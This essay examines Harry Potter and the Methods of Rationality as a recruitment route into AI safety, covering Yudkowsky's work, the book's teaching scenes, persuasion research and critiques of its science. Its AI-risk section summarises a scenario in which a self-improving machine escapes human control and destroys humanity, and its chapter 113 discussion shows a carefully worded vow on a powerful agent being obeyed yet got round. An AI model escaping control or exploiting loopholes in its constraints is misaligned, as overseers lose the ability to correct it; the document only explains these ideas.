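# Rationalist web fiction and fan fiction as a route into AI safety

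## Why people worried about AI turned to fiction

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a work of fan fiction, a story that a reader writes using another author's characters and world and normally shares for free. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), published it online in instalments between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015. It has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. In this version, Harry's adoptive father is an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at Hogwarts already trained in science. Yudkowsky uses Harry's adventures to explain ideas from cognitive science, philosophy and the scientific method.

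Many people in AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, say that this story brought them there. Yudkowsky's work in the years before he wrote it had gone badly, and both the aims of that work and its poor results help explain how a Harry Potter pastiche became an odd way into a technical field.

### The people and the organisations

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, taught himself and did not attend high school or university. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, a research charity in Berkeley, California. According to *Rifts in Rationality*, a review of Yudkowsky's collected essays by the economist James D. Miller, the institute hoped to create a superhumanly intelligent AI that would be friendly to people, or else somehow to prevent an unfriendly one.

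Yudkowsky's essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers from 2006. *Rational Magic*, in The New Atlantis, describes the blog as dealing with the many ways people deceive themselves and how they might train themselves to think better. In 2009 Yudkowsky used his share of the material to start LessWrong, a site where readers could post as well as comment. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, dates the move to early March, while other accounts give February. The essays he wrote between 2006 and 2009 are known as the Sequences, and in 2015 MIRI published more than 300 of them as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

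The people who gathered around LessWrong became the rationalist community. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* lists their interests as cognitive bias, existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and Bayesian epistemology (using the rules of probability to update beliefs as evidence comes in). Their influence extended beyond the community. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* traces a whole genre of blogging to the comments section of Overcoming Bias and credits it with an outsized influence in Silicon Valley.

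The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity close to this community, set out to turn research on thinking errors into skills people could learn in a workshop. In March 2015, a weekend cost $4,000 and Facebook had been a client, according to Vice's *The Harry Potter Fan Fiction Author*. Effective altruism, a neighbouring movement, tries to find the most effective ways to do good and funds much of AI safety. Miller illustrates its outlook with a donor who could get the same warm feeling from giving to malaria nets for poor children as to a society for curing rare diseases in cute puppies, but would do far more good with the nets.

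### The argument about AI

In Miller's summary, Yudkowsky argues that a thinking machine should be possible because the brain is a physical object that thinks. The smartest humans are probably nowhere near the limit of intelligence, since brain tissue computes inefficiently and evolution worked under constraints that engineers don't face. Unless the high-technology economy collapses first, someone will eventually build a machine considerably smarter than any person. That machine will be better than its makers at designing AI, will probably use this skill on itself, and will soon be beyond anyone's control. Nothing guarantees that it will share human values, which are the product of one particular evolutionary history. Any intelligence would arrive at the same value of π, but there is no such reason for it to arrive at human morality. Most goals, if pursued by something that powerful, would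 leave no room for people, because the atoms in their bodies have other uses. Even a machine that was merely indifferent to humanity would therefore destroy it, so its builders would have to give it the right aims, a task the field now calls alignment.

People have disputed several steps in this argument. Miller notes that evolution used enormous amounts of time, space and resources to produce the brain, so the brain's existence does not show that engineers could match it within even a thousand years. That objection has become less convincing, while Hanson's has held up better. He doubts that a smarter-than-human machine could improve itself quickly because, as Miller explains it, innovation is mostly slow and collaborative. A lone machine would have to be vastly smarter than Einstein to out-invent Intel, Apple and Google together. Miller replies that the owner of one Einstein-level program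 could run millions of copies at high speed, all working to make the program smarter.

### Teaching people to reason first

The argument that AI is dangerous takes several steps and ends with a computer wiping out humanity. It sounded like the plot of a film to most people who heard it in the 2000s. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* opens with the interviewer astonished that smart people believe things he finds preposterous. His two examples are a leading geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus and Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines.

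Yudkowsky responded by trying to teach his audience to think more clearly. In *Rationality*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he admits to a "not-so-hidden agenda". Many causes, such as atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, gain from the spread of clear thinking, he argues, because people need slightly more of it than usual to see their point. MIRI was the extreme case. He writes that after years of getting bogged down, he "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". The verb comes from programming, where a routine can call itself to solve a smaller problem before finishing the original one.

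The Sequences fit this purpose closely. Miller picks out the absurdity heuristic, the habit of dismissing whatever sounds absurd. It usually serves people well, since most absurd-sounding claims are false, but it also leads them to reject true claims that sound strange. Another idea is scope insensitivity, which means that people do not feel a thousand deaths as a thousand times worse than one. This most hurts a charity that proposes to save everybody. A third idea is inferential distance. Humans evolved in small bands where everyone knew roughly the same things, so speakers expect to make any point quickly, and listeners who hear a conclusion many steps away from what they already believe decide that the speaker is a fool. Readers who have absorbed these ideas are at least likely to hear the AI argument through to the end.

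In his book *Singularity Rising*, published in 2012 while HPMOR was still appearing, Miller called the story an "excellent marketing strategy" for Yudkowsky's pseudoscientific-sounding belief in an apocalypse, because well-made lessons in rationality could reduce a reader's scepticism. He also called the strategy "profoundly arrogant", since it assumes that people who become more rational will come to share Yudkowsky's opinions, but he thought Yudkowsky was right. Miller disclosed that he knew Yudkowsky and had given money to the Singularity Institute, so his praise comes from a supporter, and he offered no figures on whether the marketing had worked.

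One defence against the charge of arrogance is that teaching people to reason is an honest way to win them over if the AI argument is sound, and should lose Yudkowsky supporters if it is unsound. This exposes him to refutation in a way that ordinary advertising would not. But the defence only works if the lessons are neutral, and an advocate wrote them. Hanson is also an awkward case for the plan. He had written about bias for years on the same blog and knew the material as well as anyone, yet he still rejected a central step in the AI argument.

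According to Miller, Yudkowsky himself concedes that learning about biases can also be dangerous. A person who learns about them without becoming more willing to change his mind can use that knowledge to dismiss whatever he doesn't want to believe, and may end up further from the truth than he started.

A novelist who wants to make readers better at judging probabilities faces another difficulty, because evidence in the Sequences suggests that fiction makes events seem more probable than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of experts at a forecasting conference how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely the same suspension was together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, even though two events together are never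 more likely than one of them alone. The added detail made a better story, and Miller comments that people asked to predict tend to behave like drama critics.

Not everyone on LessWrong thought fiction was necessary. *MIRI strategy*, a post on the site, asked why MIRI had never produced a plain pamphlet, blog post or video to persuade the public that unfriendly AI was a serious concern, and argued that this should be its top priority. The post argued that an organisation of MIRI's size had little chance of building the first safe AI itself, but that persuading large numbers of people was realistic and would probably bring in money too. Yudkowsky did eventually make his case to the public directly. In 2023 he argued in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and in September 2025, a decade after he completed HPMOR, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It,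 Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

### From essays to stories

The idea of putting the lessons into a story predates HPMOR by about a year. In the spring of 2009 Yudkowsky was thinking about how to get more rationalists and organise them. His series *The Craft and the Community*, which ran through March and April, listed tasks and warnings for anyone who might later try to build communities devoted to better reasoning. One of its essays, "Raising the Sanity Waterline", proposes tackling the general failures of thinking behind particular errors. It argues that if every religious idea were deleted from every mind overnight, the failures that led people to accept religion would remain.

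On 19 March 2009, Yudkowsky posted *Rationalist Fiction* on LessWrong and asked which existing works let the reader watch characters use reasoning skills they had acquired through practice. The practice matters because a character who has had to learn a method can pass it on to the reader, whereas readers of the Sherlock Holmes stories mostly learn that Holmes is brilliant.

Yudkowsky had also been writing fiction. On his website, he invites other writers to borrow inventions from his earlier stories, even for commercial use. These include the beisutsukai, an imaginary order of masters of reasoning, and the baby-eating aliens of "Three Worlds Collide", a 2009 novella. In "The Sword of Good", a short parody of heroic fantasy, a hero on a quest against a dark lord notices that he has taken his companions' word for which side is good. These short pieces mostly reached people who already read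 Yudkowsky, whereas Harry Potter had an audience that had never heard of him.

He says he did not choose Harry Potter for that reason. He told Vice in 2015 that the plot "spontaneously burped itself into existence" while he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction. He offered two advantages of the choice only when asked to rationalise it afterwards: the setting is a rich one for a curious thinker, and a great many potential readers know it at least moderately well. In a much later interview about the book, Gretta's *HPMOR*, he talks about craft as novelists do, describing how he went through the cast asking how to make each character awesome, down to Crabbe and Goyle.

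Miller's account and Yudkowsky's are easier to reconcile than they look. Yudkowsky had publicly asked for stories of this kind and had been trying to write fiction, so one might well have come to him unplanned. However it began, by the middle of its run HPMOR was working as publicity, and Yudkowsky was using it that way. From February 2012 it had its own website, where the author's notes promoted the Singularity Institute and CFAR, as well as a brand of meal-replacement muffins, according to Fanlore's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Vice found a page there asking for donations to CFAR, and its reporter wondered whether he was reading fan fiction or a marketing tool for a belief system.

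### From reader to researcher

For HPMOR to have led someone into AI safety, that person must have heard of it, read enough of it to care, gone on to LessWrong or a local meetup, and some years later taken a job or started a research project on AI risk. People drop out at every step, so the readers must far outnumber the researchers. It is fairly easy to count the people who reach the last step but hard to work out how many of them are there because of the story, and the difficulty begins with the first step.

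People tend to hear about books from friends. A friend who already reads LessWrong might have recommended an essay instead, so at least some of the influence credited to the story came from knowing that friend.

People who enjoy HPMOR, which has an eleven-year-old explaining cognitive biases to adults over several hundred thousand words, probably already like science, argument and the internet, and people like that were finding LessWrong anyway. So if HPMOR readers turn up in AI safety more often than non-readers do, the story may have changed them, or it may have appealed to people who were already heading there. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the book to randomly chosen people and following them for years alongside others who did not get it, but nobody could do that with a free serial that anyone could open.

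It is also hard to pinpoint when a reader joined the community. LessWrong hosted discussion threads on HPMOR, and so many readers came to trade theories about the plot that the site had to keep opening new ones. A reader could therefore become a forum regular before reading anything about AI. Others read the essays first and then the story, and could accurately list HPMOR as an influence even though it hadn't recruited them.

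People who work on AI safety may have read the fiction many years earlier, with university courses, news about AI, friendships and job offers in between. When asked how they got started, they look for a beginning, and a vivid novel makes a better one than a gradual drift through blog posts. Yudkowsky's recollection of how the plot came to him is also weakened by hindsight, since he gave it five years later.

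Ideally, we would know how many more people work in AI safety than would have if Yudkowsky had never written HPMOR. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 researchers name HPMOR as their entry route, and that 70 of them would have found LessWrong within a couple of years anyway. The story then added 30 people, plus whatever benefit came from the other 70 arriving early.

Any estimate of how many people HPMOR brought into AI safety should subtract those it drove away. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, another LessWrong post, claims that Yudkowsky's public statements made some people less inclined to think about existential risk, and that others then avoided the subject so as not to be associated with claims people found incredible. The post gives only the writer's belief, with no count, and its complaint is about Yudkowsky's manner in general. Still, if HPMOR put off ten people who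 would otherwise have joined, the net gain falls from 30 to 20, and a survey of people who work in AI safety would miss those ten.

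## How Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality teaches and persuades

HPMOR covers Harry's first year at Hogwarts. He dislikes Ron Weasley, befriends Hermione Granger and Draco Malfoy, and starts to investigate magic by experiment. His favourite teacher, the clever and cynical Professor Quirrell, is secretly possessed by the spirit of Lord Voldemort. Quirrell persuades Harry to help a prisoner escape from Azkaban, frames Hermione for attempted murder and later arranges her death. Near the end of the school year, he forces Harry to help him take the Philosopher's Stone from a magic mirror, and they bring Hermione back to life. Voldemort then makes Harry swear not to destroy the world and orders his followers to kill him. Harry kills the followers instead, wipes Voldemort's memory and keeps the Stone, which he hopes to use to restore people's health and youth.

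Much of the teaching happens in scenes where Harry gives another child a problem to solve. Two of these scenes, one with Hermione and one with Draco, are complete enough for a reader to check the reasoning.

### The 2-4-6 task

In chapter 8, "Positive Bias", Harry meets Hermione on the train to Hogwarts. He tells her he has a rule in mind that some sets of three numbers obey, and that 2-4-6 is one of them. She can propose other sets, and he will tell her whether each one fits. He writes the rule down first and gives her the folded paper so he can't change it later. The game is a real psychology experiment, the Wason 2-4-6 task.

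Hermione tries several triplets, including 1, 3, 5 and -3, -1, 1. Both fit the rule, and she announces that the numbers go up by two each time. Harry hints that the test is harder than it looks and that only 20% of grown-ups get it right. She tries 2, 5, 8 and 10, 20, 30, which also fit, and changes her answer to say that the numbers must go up by equal steps. Then she unfolds the paper and reads that the rule allows any three numbers in increasing order.

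Every triplet that goes up by equal steps also goes up, so no triplet that fitted Hermione's final answer could have shown her that it was wrong. She needed to try one that broke her rule, such as 1-2-50. Harry would have said yes to that too, and she would have known that her rule was too narrow. In a speech reproduced in *positive bias* (2014), a post on a blog about the story's science, Harry points out that she never got a single "No", so her results would have fitted "any three numbers" just as well. He explains that people think up tests that could confirm their idea and have to learn to look for tests that could disprove it.

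Yudkowsky had already explained the task in his essay *Positive Bias*, where his example of a useful test is 20-23-26. In the chapter, he adds suspense by holding back the rule until Hermione unfolds the paper, so a reader who has been playing along can make the mistake before learning its name.

*A simpler way to think about positive test bias*, a later post by a reader of both versions, objects that they require unnatural mental gymnastics. It suggests asking only whether one's guess is too strong, that is, whether it rules out too much. This is an improvement, because confirming tests miss the error in exactly that case. If Harry's rule had been narrower than Hermione's guess, say even numbers going up by two, her ordinary test of 1-3-5 would have gotten a "No" and shown her that her guess was wrong.

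### A single gene for magic

Draco's family believes in the purity of wizard blood. He thinks wizards have grown weaker since the founding of Hogwarts because they have interbred with Muggles, who have no magic, and Squibs, who come from magical families but cannot cast spells. In chapter 22 Harry asks him how he would disprove this. The boys list six possible explanations for the decline, including that magic itself is fading, that wizard blood is mixing, and that wizards are losing knowledge of powerful spells.

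In *Chapter 23* of HPMOR, Harry explains the blood test in detail. He describes DNA as a recipe with two copies of every instruction, one from each parent, and lays out scraps of paper in pairs to show it. If many places in the recipe each add a little magic, blood can thin out, and two Squibs would mostly have Squib children and occasionally, by luck, a weak wizard. If only one place matters, people with two magic copies are wizards, people with one are Squibs, and people with none are Muggles. Each Squib parent then passes on a magic copy with probability ½, so a child of two Squibs has a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance of being a wizard, a ¼ chance of being a Muggle, and a ½ chance of being a Squib.

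Harry works out the odds for two Squibs and for a witch who marries a Squib. The same arithmetic settles the other marriages.

| Parents | Children, if a single gene decides |
|---|---|
| Two Squibs | ¼ wizards, ½ Squibs, ¼ Muggles |
| Witch and Squib | ½ wizards, ½ Squibs |
| Witch and wizard | all wizards |
| Witch and Muggle | all Squibs |

Draco has already gathered the data by asking the portraits in the castle about marriages between Squibs. When he starts to hand over his notes, Harry stops him and insists on giving his theory and prediction first, so that Draco can be sure he isn't making up a theory to fit. Harry also states his margin of error: out of forty children he would expect ten wizards, but seven or thirteen would still be a strong sign. When he reads the notes, he sees that Draco has found 28 children, six of them wizards, where the theory predicts seven.

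Harry never says how many wizards the rival theory predicts. If one in twenty children of two Squibs became a wizard by luck, a figure invented here for illustration, six or more wizards among 28 children would turn up in only about two samples out of a thousand. Six is an ordinary result if the true rate is a quarter. The count is therefore good evidence against the idea that blood is thinning, but Draco collected it by word of mouth from portraits whose acquaintances would admit to knowing Squibs. Harry also counts only the wizards, so he never checks the predicted split between Squibs and Muggles.

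Other tests show that magic isn't fading. First-year pupils eight centuries ago cast the same spells with the same power, and magical creatures are as strong as ever. Harry had also planned to look for old spells that nobody can cast any more, but an ancient enchantment, the Interdict of Merlin, stops anyone from learning powerful spells from books. He tells Draco that this test has failed before he sees Draco's results. By elimination, he concludes that wizards are losing knowledge.

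Draco accuses Harry of a trick. Harry admits that he had suspected the answer, because Hermione has Muggle parents and is the best spellcaster in their year, but he insists that he would have accepted a different result. When Draco shouts that he still believes in pure blood, Harry tells him about a man who claims to have a dragon at home. The man says the dragon is invisible, then inaudible, then permeable to flour. He always knows in advance which result he will have to explain away, so some part of him expects what anyone would expect if there were no dragon. Harry calls this "belief in belief", which means thinking it good to believe something without believing it. He offers to compare Hermione with photographs of her parents, but Draco already has an excuse for the likeness and punches him in the jaw.

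In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1 objects that Harry's favoured single-gene theory of magic had failed before he tested it. He argues that Squibs are by definition the non-magical children of wizards, and that wizards could not have such children if the theory were true. That is right if both parents are wizards, but a witch and a Squib could have a non-magical child. The theory also has trouble explaining how a witch and a Muggle could have a magical child, and J. K. Rowling's books contain several wizards with one Muggle parent, including Voldemort. Harry could save the theory by supposing that some apparent Muggles secretly carry the gene and that some wizards are not the fathers of their wives' children, but without evidence he would be making excuses for it.

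su3su2u1 also describes a theory that Harry overlooks. One gene might switch magic on while many others affect how well a person uses it, for instance by making a wrist more flexible. Draco's numbers would come out just the same, and talent could still thin out through marriage. He thinks, too, that the boys should have begun by asking whether wizards really had grown weaker, since the two most dangerous dark wizards in history were both recent. Harry had told the story of N-rays earlier in the same chapter. Physicists reported seeing these rays in the early 1900s, and they turned out not to exist.

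### How the lessons reach the reader

Both scenes follow the thoughts of the child who is wrong. The reader learns what Hermione thinks after each answer, including her irritation at Harry's superior tone. Draco feels sick on the way to the meeting before he understands why, and wishes the problem were somebody else's. Chapter 23 shows the pain of giving up a belief, which an essay might simply state, by having readers watch Draco realise that he will have to lie to his father for the rest of his life. Other chapters put the reader inside Harry's head, where parts of his personality, named after the Hogwarts houses, argue with one another.

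su3su2u1, who used to teach undergraduates, thought the technique could backfire. A reader who already knows the material can enjoy condescending to Hermione along with Harry, while one who doesn't has to share her position and put up with being talked down to. He wondered whether the story taught anyone anything or merely let people who knew some of it feel superior, and whether readers went on to the Sequences so as to change places. He asked this as an open question, and it is a plausible account of how embarrassment might move someone from the story to the essays.

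The chapter titles make it easy for readers to search online for the ideas in the story. Chapters 4 to 8 are "The Efficient Market Hypothesis", "The Fundamental Attribution Error", "The Planning Fallacy", "Reciprocation" and "Positive Bias". Several chapters, including "Belief in Belief" and "Hold Off on Proposing Solutions", share their titles with essays in the Sequences. Yudkowsky published on FanFiction.Net under the pen name Less Wrong, and he directed readers to the LessWrong site for more in his author's notes.

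*Chapter 17* of HPMOR, "Locating the Hypothesis", takes its name from a conversation in which Dumbledore gives Harry a large rock and tells him to carry it at all times, for no reason he can name. Harry replies with a calculation about a million boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and a detector that always goes off for the diamond but also goes off for half of the empty boxes. Each round of testing halves the number of false candidates. Twenty rounds divide them by 2²⁰, or about a million, which leaves roughly one false box beside the true one, and another round or two will usually settle the matter. Most of the evidence is needed just to pick a candidate out of the million, so someone who proposes carrying a rock without any evidence has skipped most of the reasoning needed to justify it.

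The passage clearly explains an idea that many people find hard, although su3su2u1 found it a comically elaborate way to show that you don't need to carry a rock around for no reason. But the rock later helps Harry kill a troll, and Dumbledore turns out to have been acting on prophecies he couldn't mention. Harry had reasoned well from what he knew and still reached the wrong conclusion about the rock.

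Yudkowsky planted many such clues. In a note at the front of the story, he promises readers that they can solve its mysteries and are meant to try. Near the end, he set a "final exam" in which readers had to work out how Harry could escape. Solving a puzzle before the hero does gives readers practice in reasoning. su3su2u1 is less impressed, because anyone who knows Rowling's books already knows that Voldemort has possessed Quirrell and wants the Stone. He adds that Yudkowsky never explains most of the rules of magic, so solutions that depend on them, including the one to the exam, seem to come out of nowhere.

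Chapters 39 to 47, the emotional high point of the middle of the book, concern death. Dumbledore tells Harry that a wise person accepts it. Harry answers that he wants to live one more day, that tomorrow he will want the same, and that by mathematical induction he therefore wants to live for ever. The argument has an obvious gap, since a person in great pain might stop wanting another day, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks there is a right time to die.

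Harry acts on this argument in a lesson that begins in *Chapter 43*, where some first-years practise the Patronus Charm, which protects against creatures called Dementors. In Rowling's books, a wizard casts it by concentrating on a happy memory. Harry can't do it at first. According to the HPMOR Wiki, he works out that Dementors are death in physical form and that the usual happy thought only shields people from their fear of it. He stops looking away from death and thinks instead of humanity one day defeating it. His Patronus destroys the Dementor, whose empty cloak is lying on the floor of its cage when *Chapter 46* opens.

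The scene rewards Harry for facing an unpleasant fact, a habit the book has been teaching since chapter 8. It also conveys Yudkowsky's own conviction that death is an evil people should try to abolish. The magic works because he wrote it that way, so the reader gets no experiment that could have come out differently. su3su2u1 thought the message didn't fit a world with ghosts and a gate to the afterlife, where the villain is the only character to have conquered death.

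### AI problems in the form of magic

The story barely mentions AI. In chapter 6, Harry is amazed that a magic pouch understands speech, something the best AI programmers have failed to achieve in 35 years. Instead, the problems that Yudkowsky associated with AI appear as problems about magic.

His fullest treatment of them is the mirror in HPMOR's *Chapter 109*, where Quirrell makes Harry read out the runes on a golden frame. They sound like nonsense, beginning "noitilov detalo partxe", but reversed and with the spaces moved, the whole line reads "I show not your face but your coherent extrapolated volition". The inscription on Rowling's mirror is also backwards, and ends with "your heart's desire". Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal Yudkowsky published in 2004, that a superintelligent AI should aim for whatever humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more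 like the people they wished to be. Rowling's inscription refers to what a person wishes for, and a machine that grants such wishes can do terrible harm by obeying. Yudkowsky's refers to what the person would ask for after thinking it through.

Quirrell then tells Harry a legend about the mirror. Some people of Atlantis foresaw the end of their world and tried to build a device that could use unlimited magic to grant wishes. Preventing the disasters that any sane person would expect from such a device was "vastly" the harder task. Hardly anyone helped, though other Atlanteans sometimes praised the project as a noble public endeavour before going back to what they were doing. The builders worked in conditions that were "pointlessly annoying" rather than heroic, and Atlantis fell before they finished.

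Apart from the magic, the legend expresses Yudkowsky's view of his own field, that making an AI powerful is easier than making it safe and that almost nobody was working on safety. It is also special pleading for a small research institute funded by donations. The legend assumes that the builders were right about the coming catastrophe, which a sceptic would dispute.

Chapter 113 is about controlling a powerful agent through careful wording. Voldemort has heard prophecies that Harry will endanger the world, so he makes Harry swear an Unbreakable Vow, a promise that magic prevents him from breaking. Harry must not destroy the world or risk its destruction. If he has no choice, he may accept a lesser destruction to avoid a greater one. If he comes to think the Vow itself is leading to the end of the world, he may act on that belief only when a friend in whom he has confided honestly agrees.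 Each clause covers a way a simpler promise could go wrong. People who try to write rules for an AI look for the same kind of failure.

Voldemort's wording of the Vow protects the world but not Voldemort. Minutes later, Harry kills Voldemort's followers and disables him without breaking it. su3su2u1 notes that the Vow later prevents Harry from lifting some of the secrecy around magic, which he hadn't foreseen.

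su3su2u1 found AI in other places as well. The Sorting Hat, which becomes aware of itself when Harry wonders whether it is, cares only about sorting children. This resembles Yudkowsky's claim that a mind can be highly intelligent and have any goal at all. Harry threatens to make the hat go through the experience again and again, and gets his way, which su3su2u1 took to mean that self-awareness had given it new goals and so undermined the claim. He later conceded that he had misread the scene while drunk, since the hat answers that Harry would never carry out the threat, and that his point was much weaker as a result.

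su3su2u1 makes a better case against secrecy. In chapter 20, Quirrell argues that nuclear physicists should have kept their discoveries from anyone not clever and disciplined enough to make them, and Harry comes to agree. A chapter later, Harry founds a secret scientific society, the Bayesian Conspiracy. su3su2u1 connects this to Yudkowsky's worries about AI research. He concedes that the position may be right, but says that science progresses through open exchange and that intelligence has never stopped anyone from dropping a bomb. The story gives him some support, because wizards are losing their knowledge under the Interdict of Merlin, a rule of secrecy.

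On its own, all this could have introduced very few readers to AI risk. The mirror appears only in chapter 109, close to the end, and a reader had to reverse the inscription and look up an unfamiliar phrase to find out that it concerned AI. Those who did would have found Yudkowsky's technical writing, but the notes and chapter titles had been directing readers to LessWrong since 2010 and were much easier to follow.

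### What psychologists know about persuasion by stories

In psychology, narrative transportation means absorption in a story. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock devised a 15-item questionnaire to measure it and used it in four experiments, reported in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). In their best-known story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs afterwards agreed with the story, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Absorbed readers also liked the sympathetic characters more and marked fewer passages when asked to pick out any that seemed false. Telling readers that the story was fiction did not make it less persuasive.

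Much of this evidence compares people who happened to be more absorbed in a story with people who were less absorbed. Someone might have found the story more gripping because they already feared psychiatric patients. The same problem applies to people who loved HPMOR and later worried about AI.

In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007) gave 81 participants either a story whose characters made true and false claims about the real world or an unrelated story. Participants who read the false claims became more inclined to believe them, and the effect was larger in a group questioned two weeks later than in a group questioned immediately. Readers were less certain of their beliefs immediately after reading, but after two weeks their confidence had returned to normal. One explanation is that people remember a claim for longer than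 they remember that it came from a story. The experiment, which spread its participants over several conditions, is too small to establish that the effect grows over time, and two weeks is short compared with the years between reading HPMOR and choosing a career.

Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard (2016) pooled experiments of this kind in *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives on Beliefs, Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors*. Across 37 studies and 7,376 people, the correlation between reading or watching a story and agreeing with its beliefs was 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the differences between people. The correlation for attitudes was 0.19. Stories therefore change minds a little on average. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but that figure comes from only five studies with 978 people.

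No published experiment appears to have tested HPMOR itself, and it differs from the stories used in experiments in ways that could strengthen or weaken any effect. A reader who finishes it has spent dozens of hours reading it and may have discussed it online for years, which should give any effect more time to work. But volunteers in an experiment read whatever they are given, while people who disliked HPMOR stopped reading. Harry's lectures may also break the absorption on which the effect is supposed to depend.

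If absorbed readers notice fewer false notes, as the research suggests, then the better HPMOR works as a novel, the less they will question what Harry tells them, which is awkward for a book about clear thinking. They might learn to look for disconfirming evidence but forget to look for it when reading HPMOR itself. Appel and Richter's participants picked up errors along with the facts, so it matters whether the science in HPMOR is correct.

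### The quality of the science

su3su2u1 gave the book 1.5 stars out of five and thought that most of its explicit references to science were wrong. He has a doctorate in a science and spent nearly a decade on calculations for the search for the Higgs boson, so the physics upset him most. His standard example comes from chapter 2, and LessWrong's page for the story, *The Methods of Rationality*, quotes the passage as Harry's first encounter with magic. Professor McGonagall turns into a cat. Harry protests that she has violated the conservation of energy, and that giving this up destroys unitarity and allows signals to travel faster than light.

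In quantum mechanics, unitarity means that the probabilities of all possible outcomes always add up to one. Conservation of energy has a different basis. The mathematician Emmy Noether discovered that it holds because the laws of physics don't change over time. su3su2u1 points out that a theory can keep unitarity and lose conservation of energy, so the disaster Harry describes doesn't follow. McGonagall had also just levitated Harry's father, which breaks the same law, and Harry hadn't minded.

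Chapter 28 contains a mistake closer to the book's own subject. Wizards believe they can transform only whole objects. Harry reasons that an object is just a way of thinking about a mass of particles. After several failures, he transforms part of an object by picturing it in terms of what he takes to be the true mathematics of quantum mechanics. Rationalists would say that he has stopped confusing the map with the territory, meaning a description with the thing it describes. su3su2u1 replies that physics has several equivalent mathematical descriptions of the same system and no way to tell which one is real. Harry has therefore mistaken a new map for the territory. The plot depends on his success, because the spell later saves his life.

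su3su2u1 was less critical of the psychology. He thought the book gave a decent account of the fundamental attribution error, the habit of blaming behaviour on character when circumstances explain it. But he pointed out that Harry misuses the planning fallacy, which gives chapter 6 its title. The fallacy concerns people's estimates for finishing a task, and Harry applies it to general optimism about whether he will need a first-aid kit. Later in the chapter Harry nearly runs out of money while shopping, which would have illustrated the fallacy well. su3su2u1 also consulted a friend with a doctorate in brain research, who said that in chapter 27 Harry presents a disputed theory of empathy as settled fact.

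Some of these complaints may matter little to a reader who wants to think better and will never need to know what unitarity is. A comment on the website of the HPMOR Podcast (2019), an audiobook of the story, goes further in the book's defence and claims that none of its experiments or their results are made up. This is true of the 2-4-6 task, which the comment cites, but can't be true of the experiments on magic. Yudkowsky also says in his opening note that all the science he mentions is real, but he warns that not everything his hero does is a lesson in wisdom and that the darker characters give untrustworthy advice. su3su2u1 thought this made matters worse, because Harry is often wrong and Voldemort often speaks for the author, so a beginner can't tell which lessons to keep. He granted that someone who looked up every reference would learn a great deal.

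His other main complaint is that Harry seldom does experiments. After ten chapters, su3su2u1 had found one paragraph of experiments, in which Harry asks his pouch for gold in different words. In chapter 14, Harry wonders about Comed-Tea, a drink that people always end up spitting out in surprise. He decides that it can't cause the surprising events and must instead make people want to drink just before one happens, but he doesn't test the idea. In chapter 25, titled "Hold Off on Proposing Solutions", he reasons over breakfast that some engineer must have built a source of magic and told it to respond to a particular genetic marker, then connects this to Atlantis. su3su2u1 calls this method Aristotelian science, in which Harry looks at something, thinks hard and knows the answer.

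The charge fairly describes how Harry usually solves problems, but he does complete some experiments. In chapter 17 he tries to use a time machine to factorise a large number, reasoning that the only consistent history is one in which his future self sends back the right answer. Instead, he receives a slip of paper with a warning not to mess with time. In chapter 22 he suspects that the exact words of spells don't matter, so he secretly alters some and has Hermione cast them. The altered spells fail, and Harry has to accept that exact words such as "Wingardium Leviosa" really are necessary. Even su3su2u1 liked that scene, because the world proved Harry wrong for once.

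Experiments become rarer as the plot takes up more of the story. TV Tropes, a fan-edited catalogue of storytelling devices, lists Harry's quest for the real rules of magic under "Aborted Arc", its term for a storyline that an author drops.

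## Serial publication and the size of the readership

Yudkowsky posted the first 62 chapters of HPMOR in nine months, finishing them by the end of November 2010. In a note that Fanlore reproduces, he said he had written 365,000 words in that time. The other 60 chapters took him more than four years. He blamed the slowdown partly on his audience. He said he had come to enjoy reading reviews more than writing, had promised chapters by fixed dates so that impatient fans would stop refreshing the page, and had begun to hold what he called "a wacky fanfiction" to the standards of literature.

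Yudkowsky also had other work. HPMOR's *Progress Update*, from spring 2012, warns that a long break will follow chapter 85. He spent the following weeks preparing CFAR workshops, writing a wedding ceremony for two friends and rescuing data from failed hard drives. That November he had written 18,000 words of chapter 86 but had still posted nothing. HPMOR's *Progress Report, Mar 2014* says that he had finished chapter 102 but was holding it until the summer so that readers would have something in the middle of the next long gap. In *Progress Report, Jun 2014*, Yudkowsky (2014) asked whether any reader could lend him a quiet holiday home. An anonymous sponsor paid for a month in a remote house in North Carolina, and MIRI, his employer, agreed that finishing the story was a wise use of his time. The last 20 chapters came out in under seven weeks, ending on 14 March 2015.

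### How the audience gathered

The first four chapters each drew fewer than 40 reviews in their first week on FanFiction.Net, where a "review" can be a comment of any length. Chapter 5, in which Harry meets Draco, drew 326. Yudkowsky encouraged reviews, and in spring 2010 he offered to tell the whole plot to anyone who could guess what the last line of chapter 9 referred to. A fan on a rival forum complained that the offer had brought in 500 reviews in less than a week. Yudkowsky also rewarded fan artists by naming minor characters after them. In a note to chapter 64, he asked readers to blog, tweet and recommend the story, adding that Hermione would be sad if they didn't help to spread rationality.

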